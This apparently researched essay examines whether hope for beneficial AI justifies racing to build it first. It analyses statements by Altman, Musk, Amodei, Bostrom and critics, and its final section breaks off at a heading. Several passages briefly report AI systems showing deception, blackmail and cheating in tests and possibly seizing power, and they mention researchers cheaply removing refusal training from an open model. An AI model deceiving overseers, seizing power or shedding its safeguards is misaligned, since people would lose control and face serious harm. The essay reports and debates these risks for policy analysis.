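# Does hope for a good AI future justify racing to build it first?

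## What conditional optimism is, and how it becomes a case for building first

Conditional optimism is the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will bring very large benefits if people build and govern it well. It includes no estimate of how likely they are to do so. Several heads of leading AI companies hold this view, and some of them conclude that careful people should build the technology before less careful people do. People have cited that conclusion as a reason to found AI companies, raise money for them and keep advanced chips away from China. Someone can share the optimism without accepting the conclusion, though people often present the two together.

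In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he sent Musk a plan for the lab that became OpenAI. The lab would aim to "create the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power, and safety "should be a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all." Both emails appear in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. Field's running list, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, records the June exchange as Exhibit 5 at the April 2026 trial. KTVU's *Live updates* reported the verdict as a win for Altman,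 but the verdict has no bearing on whether the reasoning in the emails is sound.

The plan is optimistic on the condition that a foundation owns the technology, uses it "for the good of the world" and treats safety as essential. It also calls for building the technology "first", before Google. Altman says little about why the winner of that race would also be the safe one. The closest he comes is saying that spreading AI's power among individuals "seems the safest", with five people deciding the hard cases. In May he had promised that the lab would support all regulation. In June, according to the copy of his email in The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, he suggested holding back a public letter calling for regulation until the lab was under way.

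### The terms

What Altman called "general AI" is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. Some definitions require more. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that are very capable but badly aligned. A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI.

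The conditional claim is "if it is done right, the upside is enormous". The race claim is "so we must build it before less careful actors do". Despite the "so", the race claim doesn't follow from the conditional claim on its own, because the conditional claim is only about what a technology could do in good circumstances. The race claim is also about who should build it, how soon, and what everyone else will do in the meantime.

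### The size of the hope

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written at length about both the benefits and the dangers of advanced AI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world with such AI "if everything goes right". He dislikes the term AGI and instead uses "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and it is well beyond AGI as defined above.

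Amodei's central prediction is that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in biology within five to ten years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in the field. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talented researchers is what holds such discoveries back, millions of artificial ones could make them at least ten times as often, which would produce the pace he predicts. He does not predict a hundredfold increase, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

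From this he predicts prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years. For poor countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% economic growth a year. He is less sure of this, since economies depend on institutions and on people's willingness to change, and he warns that any of his predictions could easily be wrong.

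Amodei's argument is about how large the benefits could be. He gives reasons to think that a capable and cooperative system could do a great deal for medicine, but he gives no probability that the system will be cooperative. He acknowledges this in passing when he discusses the limits that laws and ethics would place on AI. An aligned AI would respect them, he says, and with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". His essay can therefore support the conditional claim, but not an estimate of how likely the good outcome is.

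Amodei's explanation in the essay of why Anthropic had talked so little about benefits matters more for the race. He wrote that market forces make the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, whereas human choices can greatly change the risks. If he is right, anyone who gives the end of cancer as the reason for one more AI company overlooks that others would have produced many of the cures anyway. A careful company could claim credit for however much it reduces the risk, but not for most of the cures.

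Amodei's optimism does not extend to peace and government. He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favor democracy as he expects it to favor health, since it can help both sides of a conflict and is well suited to propaganda and surveillance. Because he thinks the good outcome will not come by itself, he argues for a race in which democracies must have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

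### The dangers and the "middle way"

Amodei's companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on January 26, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings, but the warnings put the earlier hopes in proportion. Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word, so the dangers and the cures come from the same technology. He asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and that a national security adviser has to list what could go wrong.

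The adviser would worry first about what this new country wants. Amodei thinks AI systems could seize power, since developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in tests. But he thinks people who call this inevitable mistake a vague theoretical argument for proof. The second worry is misuse by terrorists. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The third is that a government or company could use the AI systems to take power for itself. The remaining worries are mass unemployment with extreme concentration of wealth, and side effects of very fast change that nobody can yet identify.

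When he discusses seizing power, he ranks the actors who concern him: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with strong AI industries, then other undemocratic states with large data centers, and then AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one. The ranking also complicates the race claim, because it lists the people who are supposed to win the race for everyone's sake among the dangers.

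Amodei puts no number on any of this, though he thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. In January he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company does not build the technology, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that even if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody has a way to make them stop. By September his position on slowing had changed considerably and he was calling on the industry to slow down, but he still did not propose a halt.

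Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also has his shortest account of why Anthropic exists. He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or puts AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, while "building it too fast is reckless". He says Anthropic has "sought a middle way" by trying to build carefully, succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

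The case against abstaining rests on two possible harms, that humanity would lose the technology's benefits or that authoritarian powers would get ahead. The first happens only if nobody else builds the technology, or if those who do build it badly or keep the benefits for themselves. The second requires somebody else to build it. Amodei joins the two with "or", so he does not contradict himself, but a listener can easily add them together and overestimate the harm of abstaining. A company can also take many positions between not building and building too fast, and the phrase "middle way" does not specify one.

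*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, states the company's position more carefully. It acknowledges that Anthropic thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and is developing it anyway. It describes this as "a calculated bet", not a contradiction, because "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. By calling this a bet, Anthropic concedes that it could lose. The bet also rests on a different condition from the hope. The hope depends on people building AI well, while the bet depends on powerful AI arriving whatever Anthropic does, so evidence for one does not support the other.

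### Three versions of the race claim

"Before less careful actors do" can mean several things, and the differences decide what would count as success.

The boldest version of the argument is that the careful builder must be first. Altman made this argument in emails in 2015, and his OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever turned it into a list of requirements in a July 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk. Sutskever wrote that to be in the business of building safe AGI, the lab needed the best AI results every year, more than eight times as many specialized chips as soon as possible, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough money, it would have "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". All of these requirements for safe AGI were about getting ahead. Competitive pressure can also affect safeguards, such as OpenAI's non-profit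 status. In a December 2016 email that Field also lists, Musk worried that Google's AI lab DeepMind was pulling ahead and wrote that setting OpenAI up as a non-profit might have been "the wrong move" because it lowered the sense of urgency.

Anthropic's bet requires only that its models be near the front. Askell and colleagues explain that commercial success pays for research on the most capable models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Second or third place would be enough for that. But to stay near the leader, a company that holds this view has to speed up whenever the leader does, even if it never wanted to win.

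In the third version, the race is between countries. In 2024 Amodei set out an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds quickly and blocks its adversaries' access to the same equipment. The coalition then uses its lead to gain military superiority, and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that join. By January 2026 he had added that democracies could "spend" their lead on building more carefully, while a common legal framework handled the race among their own companies. He also said they should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

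This version gives Anthropic no reason to outrun OpenAI, since a lead over China by either company would be enough. It could even support a slower race within the United States, provided the lead over China was safe. Anyone who cites China to justify competition between the two companies needs another argument.

OpenAI has moved toward the national version since 2015. In December 2024 it said it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". This is a claim for racing without the condition, since it concerns one country and doesn't mention care. Musk, who started xAI in 2023, still speaks of both the hope and the danger. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the jury AI "could kill us all", and that he used *Terminator* to illustrate the bad outcome and *Star Trek* the good one. He traced OpenAI's founding to a quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him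 a "specieist" for siding with humans against machines. His testimony is about why OpenAI had to exist in 2015 and doesn't justify xAI in 2026.

In their correspondence, OpenAI's founders treated Google DeepMind as the company to beat. They agreed that the wrong person must not build AGI first, but within two years they were no longer sure that this person was outside OpenAI. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They then told Musk that the company structure he wanted could make him a dictator.

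### Those who would not race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI, divides people who worry about AI safety into two camps. Camp A would "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B would not race at all, because its members expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable, to strip people of power or to kill everyone.

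Tegmark cites two public statements as evidence of the split. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a warning about extinction from AI alongside people from Camp B. In 2025 Tegmark helped organize a statement against building superintelligence that is unsafe or that the public does not want, and he says he offered it to the chief executives of all the American frontier companies. None signed. They could have had many reasons for refusing, and Tegmark is a party to the dispute, so we can infer little about their motives from the missing signatures.

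He also associates Camp A with voluntary commitments and Camp B with binding standards like those for medicines. Amodei fits this division poorly, because he holds two versions of the race claim but has also asked for export controls, laws requiring companies to disclose their risks and, since September, coordinated limits on the speed of progress.

A member of Camp B can want every cure on Amodei's list and believe that AI could deliver many of them. Tegmark expects binding standards to allow powerful, controllable tools that do science, cure diseases and raise productivity. He would hold back only full superintelligence, until someone can show that it meets the standards. The camps disagree about whether these cures require superintelligence soon, and whether anyone can prevent a race to it.

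Some critics would refuse to join the race even if nobody could stop it. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* answered Altman's reasoning with the New Testament line that temptations are bound to come, but woe to anyone through whom they come. On this view, Altman could have been right in 2015 that nobody would stop AI and still have had no good reason to speed it up.

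## Writing out the premises that lead from the hope to the race

Accepting the conditional claim does not by itself give a person a reason to do anything in particular. People who put the chance of building AI well at 5% and at 95% can both make the claim, though they should probably make very different plans. It would be just as true if an international laboratory built the technology in 2060. To reach the race claim, a speaker has to add premises, and most speakers leave several of them unstated.

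### The missing premises

A company's version of the argument needs six, where "we" means whoever is making it:

1. Someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever we do.
2. That builder would be careless enough to endanger the good outcome.
3. We are more careful, by a wide enough margin to matter.
4. Building first, or near the front, lets us shape the result.
5. Our entry does not raise the risk by more than our care lowers it.
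6. No better option, such as coordination, is open.

If nobody else would build the technology soon, the company would be creating the danger it wants to manage. It would then have to justify the whole risk instead of the difference between itself and a rival. Karpf (2026) rejects the premise that someone else will build it anyway, writing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

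If others will build AI carefully, the good outcome will come without a new company. Such a company might still want customers and profit, but it could not claim to be rescuing anyone.

If the others are careless and we are only slightly better, winning changes little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes something like this view of Anthropic. He accepts that the company pulls its rivals toward better practices, but calls the standard it sets "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, a world in which everyone copies Anthropic could still end badly. That would leave a case for stricter rules for all the companies, including Anthropic.

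If leading the race gives no control over the result, careful people can do as much good from outside by publishing safety research or advising governments. Those who think the first builder will control the result often expect a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. Anthropic claims only that being at the front gives it influence. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for speed.

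Our entry can raise the risk even if we are the most careful builder in the field. In an invented example, a rival's system carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and ours would carry 15%. Entering gives us a one-in-three chance of building the system that matters, so our care lowers the overall risk by a third of five percentage points, or about 1.7 points. If the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds two points to every builder's risk, our entry raises the overall risk by about 0.3 points. In that case, careful people should stay out even if the other five premises are true.

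According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, and fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead could push responsible developers to cut corners. A company that cuts corners to stay near the front gives up some of the safety margin that was its reason for being there.

Racing may be better than doing nothing but worse than another available option. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice as supporters of a race see it. Each of two rivals gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Only the order of the scores matters. Each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3. Supporters of racing tend to stress that each rival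 does better by racing, but even on their assumptions, an agreement both sides could enforce would be better for both.

The argument that a nation should race needs different premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon, it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is racing or will race. None of these is about being careful, because the argument is about self-interest, so a speaker who moves from "we are careful" to "we are American" has changed arguments. To claim that a country *morally* ought to race, the speaker must also hold that its victory would be much better for the world.

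### What "done right" has to cover

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* sets out five conditions for success: the technical problems of AI safety are solved, safety is practiced universally and backed by law, AI strengthens democracy and global stability, it expands prosperity, and everyone shares the benefits. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes in the foreword that Anthropic controls some outcomes directly and can reach others only with partners. A laboratory can do a great deal about the first condition but much less about the others without legislatures, foreign governments and voters.

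"Done right" therefore covers at least alignment, preventing misuse, preventing a seizure of power, and sharing the benefits. Success at one may not help with the others and can make them harder. An AI system that follows instructions is aligned with its user, and Amodei compares a nation of such systems to "a country of mercenaries", available to terrorists and dictators as well as to scientists. He also warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could produce a surveillance state, in which case governments would have prevented misuse by concentrating power.

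A separate premise is that the benefits will be shared. Amodei argues that democracy depends partly on the economy's need for ordinary people. If AI does most of the work, people could lose that leverage even without a coup or a rogue AI. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy and that Musk's, at roughly $700 billion in January, was already a larger share.

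Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add dangers that good engineering would not remove. A country might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, before anyone has built a system to align. People might also gradually hand over decisions to AI systems that each do what their users want, until nobody can take those decisions back. The two philosophers argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so a reason to dismiss one is seldom a reason to dismiss the rest.

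Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, makes the most general version of this argument. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) points out that a fully obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage in the hands of Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that made sarin gas. He thinks people who worry only about machines escaping control ask the wrong question, because the amount of power a system gives whoever directs it matters more.

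He argues in later talks that understanding biology well enough to design new therapies also means understanding it well enough to design new plagues. A company can train its own model to refuse to help design plagues, but others can remove that training. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, which spent only a few hundred dollars making an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Armies and rival companies may also never add such limits. One careful company's aligned model therefore leaves the rest of the world as exposed as before. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares the problem with fire. People changed buildings, materials and laws rather than making matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

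The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose, and this time they would have superintelligence to help. Amodei likewise expects AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. Nielsen answers that many defenses depend on institutions, which move more slowly than discovery. His conclusion also depends on there being cheap, devastating technologies that are hard to defend against. He thinks this is likely but admits he is relying on intuition. Someone who doesn't share that intuition can still accept his narrower point that an obedient AI isn't necessarily safe.

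Anyone making the race claim therefore needs to specify what a company is "more careful" about. A company may be the best in the world at alignment yet have no way to stop a government from misusing its models, or any influence over who gets the wealth. Its lead in alignment is then a reason to trust it with alignment only. Nielsen adds that alignment work also makes products more attractive to customers and so speeds up the whole field. If so, some of the company's care counts both for and against the fifth premise.

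### A worked example: "both infeasible and undesirable"

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

| Part of the sentence | What it bears on | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping or pausing is "infeasible" | Someone will build it anyway; coordination is not open | Asserted here, argued in January |
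| Authoritarian states must not build AI first | The other builder would be worse | Asserted here, argued in part elsewhere |
| AI has great benefits | The conditional claim | Asserted here, argued at length in *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| Building AI safely is possible | "Done right" is within reach | Asserted as a belief |
| "We would stop" | None of the six premises; a promise | Asserted |

All three reasons are about whether stopping would be good, and none of them shows that it can't happen. His case for that is the January argument that others would carry on regardless, because the recipe for powerful AI is simple, the technology is valuable and no one could do much to enforce a halt. This is a serious argument, but the point about enforcement describes only what exists now, and governments could build more.

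The reason about authoritarian states counts against stopping alone, because a halt that China joined would not let China build AI first. So this reason assumes that a joint halt is out of reach, and the claim that stopping is "undesirable" partly depends on the claim that it is "infeasible". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei doesn't specify which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be or how long it would last.

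Delaying AI's benefits would harm some people. In September, Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. But a pause would permanently deprive people of the benefits only if they died waiting or if something prevented a restart. In the same essay, Amodei said that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers spent it on alignment. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. So he accepts that some delay can be worthwhile. The benefits alone cannot make a pause undesirable, since that also depends on how long it lasts and what people do with it.

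Amodei says the safety risk depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. These are reasons to think that care changes the risk, but they do not show that enough care would make it "very small", as he also says. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with it directly. He says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

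Anthropic has promised to stop if it decides that nobody could build AI safely, even though authoritarian states might carry on. By Amodei's own account, then, fear of those states is not enough to justify building AI. Safety must also be possible, and this is the most important of his reasons. Whether the company would keep its promise is a separate factual question.

The sentence leaves out three premises: that Anthropic is more careful by enough to matter, that a place at or near the front lets it shape the result, and that its presence lowers the risk overall. Amodei discusses the last two elsewhere in the essay. He says Anthropic set out to make the total risk lower than it would be without the company. As evidence, he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then took much more interest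 in that practice. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He does not estimate the size of either effect, so readers cannot tell which is larger.

The claim that a pause is infeasible is also independent of the claim that it is undesirable. Connor Leahy and Gabe, who have discussed pauses with safety researchers, investors and politicians, report that too many of them say it would be great if progress toward AGI stopped, but that it can't. People who believe this should welcome any new way to verify a pause, whereas those who think a pause is undesirable have no reason to look for one.

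Anthropic's other statements fall in between. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a skeptical blog post, quotes the company as saying that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. A company can want this option without wanting to use it yet, but wanting it is a reason to work on making a pause feasible. Askell and colleagues go further in Claude's constitution, writing that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with "more caution, less commercial pressure". On that view, much of the objection to slowing down comes from the current state of the world and could weaken if that changed.

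### What the hope is good for

In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, describes a sound use for hope about AI. He distinguishes spectators, who estimate the odds of success, from participants, who look for ways to bring it about. A participant starts from a successful outcome and works backward to what it requires. If a good future needs solutions to three problems, someone working on one of them can assume that others will solve the other two, because work on the first will be wasted if the other two aren't solved.

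Drexler applies this to superintelligence. He thinks people must be able to steer it "or nothing else matters", so planners should assume they can and ask what superintelligence would then make possible. For instance, it could prove that important software has no security holes. This assumption is not a forecast, and Drexler says he isn't an optimist.

The method is good for finding plans, but it can't settle whether to race. Racing and waiting differ largely in how likely they are to leave people able to steer the result, and a planner who assumes success either way ignores that difference. For this decision, a participant does need to estimate the odds of success, or at least how much each option would change them.

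Drexler's own examples weigh against a race. He expects superintelligence to intensify competition for resources, but suggests that people could reduce that competition by recognizing how much abundance superintelligence might bring. If there is enough for everyone, countries have less reason to fight over who gets it first.

The same hope can support waiting. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He wants to hold back dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely, so every cure on Amodei's list could still arrive later. Amodei's own hopes lead him to propose, as the third step of his September plan, trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Nielsen's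 optimism leads him to want more spending on the kinds of safety that markets undersupply. He calls his approach "coceleration", meaning that safety, including defenses outside the AI systems, should speed up along with capabilities.

### Common mistakes

Critics sometimes supply premises that a speaker rejects. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "admits" Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top. Amodei does concede that being ahead speeds up the field, but in the same essay he denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Mowshowitz may well be right about what Anthropic's conduct amounts to, but he has to argue for that conclusion. Refuting the claim that the careful builder must come first would not refute Anthropic's claim about staying near the front. Critics can also make the opposite mistake of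 treating a premise as unsupported because one sentence leaves it out, when the speaker has defended it elsewhere, as Amodei did with "infeasible".

Supporters of a race tend to infer too much from the premise that someone will build the technology anyway. At most, that premise removes one objection to taking part, and it doesn't excuse any harm a new entrant adds.

Some people also attack the hope when what they object to is the race. Whether AI will double the human lifespan has little bearing on the argument of someone who wants to build it first because they fear China.

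The six premises are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities does not give the probability that the whole argument is sound. Giving each premise an 80% chance, for example, does not imply a 26% chance for the argument. If governments can coordinate to hold AI back, it is no longer true that someone will build it soon regardless, so the first premise and the last tend to be true or false together.

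## Testing whether a speaker switches between the modest claim and the bold one

Anyone who makes the race claim should be able to say which of the missing premises they accept, and why. Some speakers may defend the hope instead. In an invented example, the head of an AI company tells investors that the company must build superintelligence before its careless rivals do. A journalist asks whether racing makes a disaster more likely. The executive replies that AI could cure cancer if people build it well, and asks whether the journalist is against curing cancer. The journalist isn't, and drops the subject. A week later, the executive repeats the race claim to another group of investors.

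The executive has defended the conditional claim but keeps using the race claim as if the two were the same, a pattern called a motte-and-bailey.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, took the name from a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but dark and damp. The bailey is the land around it, where people want to be, protected by little more than a ditch. The defenders retreat to the tower when attackers come in force and return to the land when the attackers give up. Shackel compares the bailey to a claim that people want to hold but can't defend well, and the motte to a duller claim that they can defend. He writes that people maintain such a doctrine by "systematic vacillation" between the two claims.

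His simplest example is what he calls a Troll's Truism, an ambiguous statement that is trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on another. The title of Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's book *The Social Construction of Reality* suggests that people make the facts. Early in the book, however, they explain that they mean the construction of beliefs, and hardly anyone would deny that people form their beliefs in society.

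A speaker can also redefine a word. Michel Foucault wrote that truth "is already power", but he also defined truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaces "truth" with this definition in Foucault's text, and the result is a set of fairly ordinary remarks about institutions. Readers can try this substitution on any passage where they suspect a word has two meanings.

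Shackel later corrected people who called the motte-and-bailey a fallacy, which is a bad argument, when it is a doctrine, or body of claims. Someone commits a fallacy by offering arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. In the AI debate, this would mean using Amodei's reasons for expecting faster progress in biology to argue that one particular company has to be first.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the idea widely known. In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), he describes people who make a bold claim, retreat to an obvious one when challenged, insist they meant that all along, and return to the bold one once the argument is over. In one of his examples, the seller of a quack remedy promises to cure cancer. When shown that the remedy doesn't work, the seller replies that people need hope and that even a placebo can comfort them, then goes back to promising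 cures to patients who know less. In another example, some people define the "singularity" as a time when technology becomes too different to imagine, which few would rule out. Elsewhere they use it to mean an intelligence explosion, a specific and much less certain scenario in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter.

Alexander thinks the tactic works because people often argue about vague clouds of ideas instead of specific propositions. He also describes its mirror image, the weak man, in which a critic attacks a real but unrepresentative opponent because that person is easier to refute. Two people who know both terms can accuse each other of using these tactics indefinitely. He suggests replacing the disputed word with the claim it stands for. A speaker who gives up the word "race" has to say whether they mean that one company should be first, that it only needs to be near the front, or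 that one country should be ahead of another.

### What the charge requires

To show that a speaker is using a motte-and-bailey, a critic needs evidence that the speaker makes both claims, that one is clearly bolder than the other, that the speaker retreats to the modest claim when somebody challenges the bold one, and that the speaker relies on the bold one again afterwards.

Switching requires a speaker to return to the bold claim after retreating to the modest one, and critics can easily forget to check for that return. A speaker who retreats and stays there has conceded the point, as people should when they lose an argument. In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, and by September he was asking for the industry to slow down. That is a change of mind, and it would be a switch only if he went back to the January position whenever it was useful.

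A speaker can also move from the conditional claim to the race claim without switching, provided they state the premises in between. Suppose someone says that AI could bring enormous benefits, that rivals will build it carelessly, that their own company is much safer, and that it should therefore be first. The argument may be bad, but a critic can pick out the premise about careless rivals and ask for evidence. In a motte-and-bailey, the critic never gets to test the premises, because the speaker stops defending the bold claim as soon as anyone attacks it.

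Movements are harder to judge than individuals because their members can want different things. Some hope that AI will cure diseases and don't care who builds it, while others want to win a race and seldom mention cures. If a medical researcher makes the conditional claim and the head of an AI company makes the race claim, neither has switched. Shackel thinks critics can still object to a doctrine when some of its followers make the bold claims and are shielded from criticism by others who defend the modest ones. That seems fair, but the critic has to show that these people profess the same doctrine. Even then, the objection applies to the doctrine and is no reason to call either person dishonest.

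### Bostrom and the people now alive

Bostrom is best known for warning about superintelligence, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) mostly favors building it fairly soon. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future. People now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously, so for them even a high risk of catastrophe could be worth taking. If future generations count as well, extinction is a far greater loss, and Bostrom's work from 2003 suggests that even a very long delay could be justified if it made extinction less likely.

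In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this restriction "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks that if critics called the recommendations in Bostrom's paper reckless, Bostrom could answer that he had only worked out what one moral perspective implies. Häggström admits that this exchange is hypothetical, but he is still "infuriated by the motte-and-bailey tactic" he thinks Bostrom has set himself up to use.

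Something close to that exchange did take place on LessWrong, an online forum, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One commenter, apparently Jan Kulveit, expected people to quote the paper "in informal motte-and-bailey way". Bostrom replied that this was plausible, and that it was also true of much of his other writing. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, or that it was "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". It might be one part of a more plausible view, he wrote, so it was worth finding out what it implied. (The commenter had the labels the wrong way round. In Shackel's terms the narrow calculation is the motte, because it is easier to defend, and the vague sense that people should speed up is the bailey.)

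Bostrom stated the limit before critics raised it. The subtitle of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and he says early on that he is leaving the impersonal view for later work. He emphasizes in a note at the top of the LessWrong copy that anyone who wants to know the best timing all things considered would have to consider other important factors. When a commenter said that he should have put his main assumptions up front, he asked, "More up front than in the title?" The commenter replied that the title did not make the assumption clear, since existing people also care about the future of humanity. Bostrom also pointed out that several of his earlier papers had taken the impersonal view, and asked whether his critic would condemn those too.

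Even so, parts of the paper read as if there were no such limit. Yudkowsky and Soares, two researchers who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could "equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This looks like one of Shackel's Troll's Truisms. It is trivially true that everyone now alive will eventually die without an enormous advance in medicine, but much less obvious that this is comparable to everyone dying at once and leaving no descendants. One commenter objected that Bostrom had set this difference aside. The difference matters much less on the person-affecting view. Bostrom states in his abstract that he takes that view, but he explains it only after this passage.

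His comparison with surgery has the same problem. He says developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The comparison works if the patient is each person now alive, but not if the patient is the species, which carries on after its members die.

Bostrom puts the modest and bold claims side by side in the paper's conclusion. He writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In the next sentence he offers a possible practical lesson, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is probably the line readers will remember best. He means that developers should move quickly toward AGI and be prepared to slow down shortly before they fully deploy it.

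Bostrom comes closest to a real retreat over his simple go/no-go model, in which the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. He appears to have told a critic that the model is not meant to show that a risk of up to 97% is "acceptable", yet the table containing that figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The critic then explained that the risk was acceptable according to the model, not according to Bostrom, and the heading can be read the same way.

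The charge that Bostrom switches between the two claims is unproven. He has made claims of different strength and stressed the modest one under criticism, but neither the paper nor the discussion shows him returning to the bold one afterwards. He would be switching if he cited this paper in advising a government to hurry toward AGI and did not mention that the paper leaves out future generations. Publishing the impersonal analysis would count in his favor, although he says it might never get done.

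Häggström also faults Bostrom for choosing to publish the person-affecting analysis now and postpone the other, when a badly built superintelligence might arrive before the second paper does. This verdict doesn't resolve that complaint, because he would object even if Bostrom had attached the condition to every sentence.

### Clark's headline

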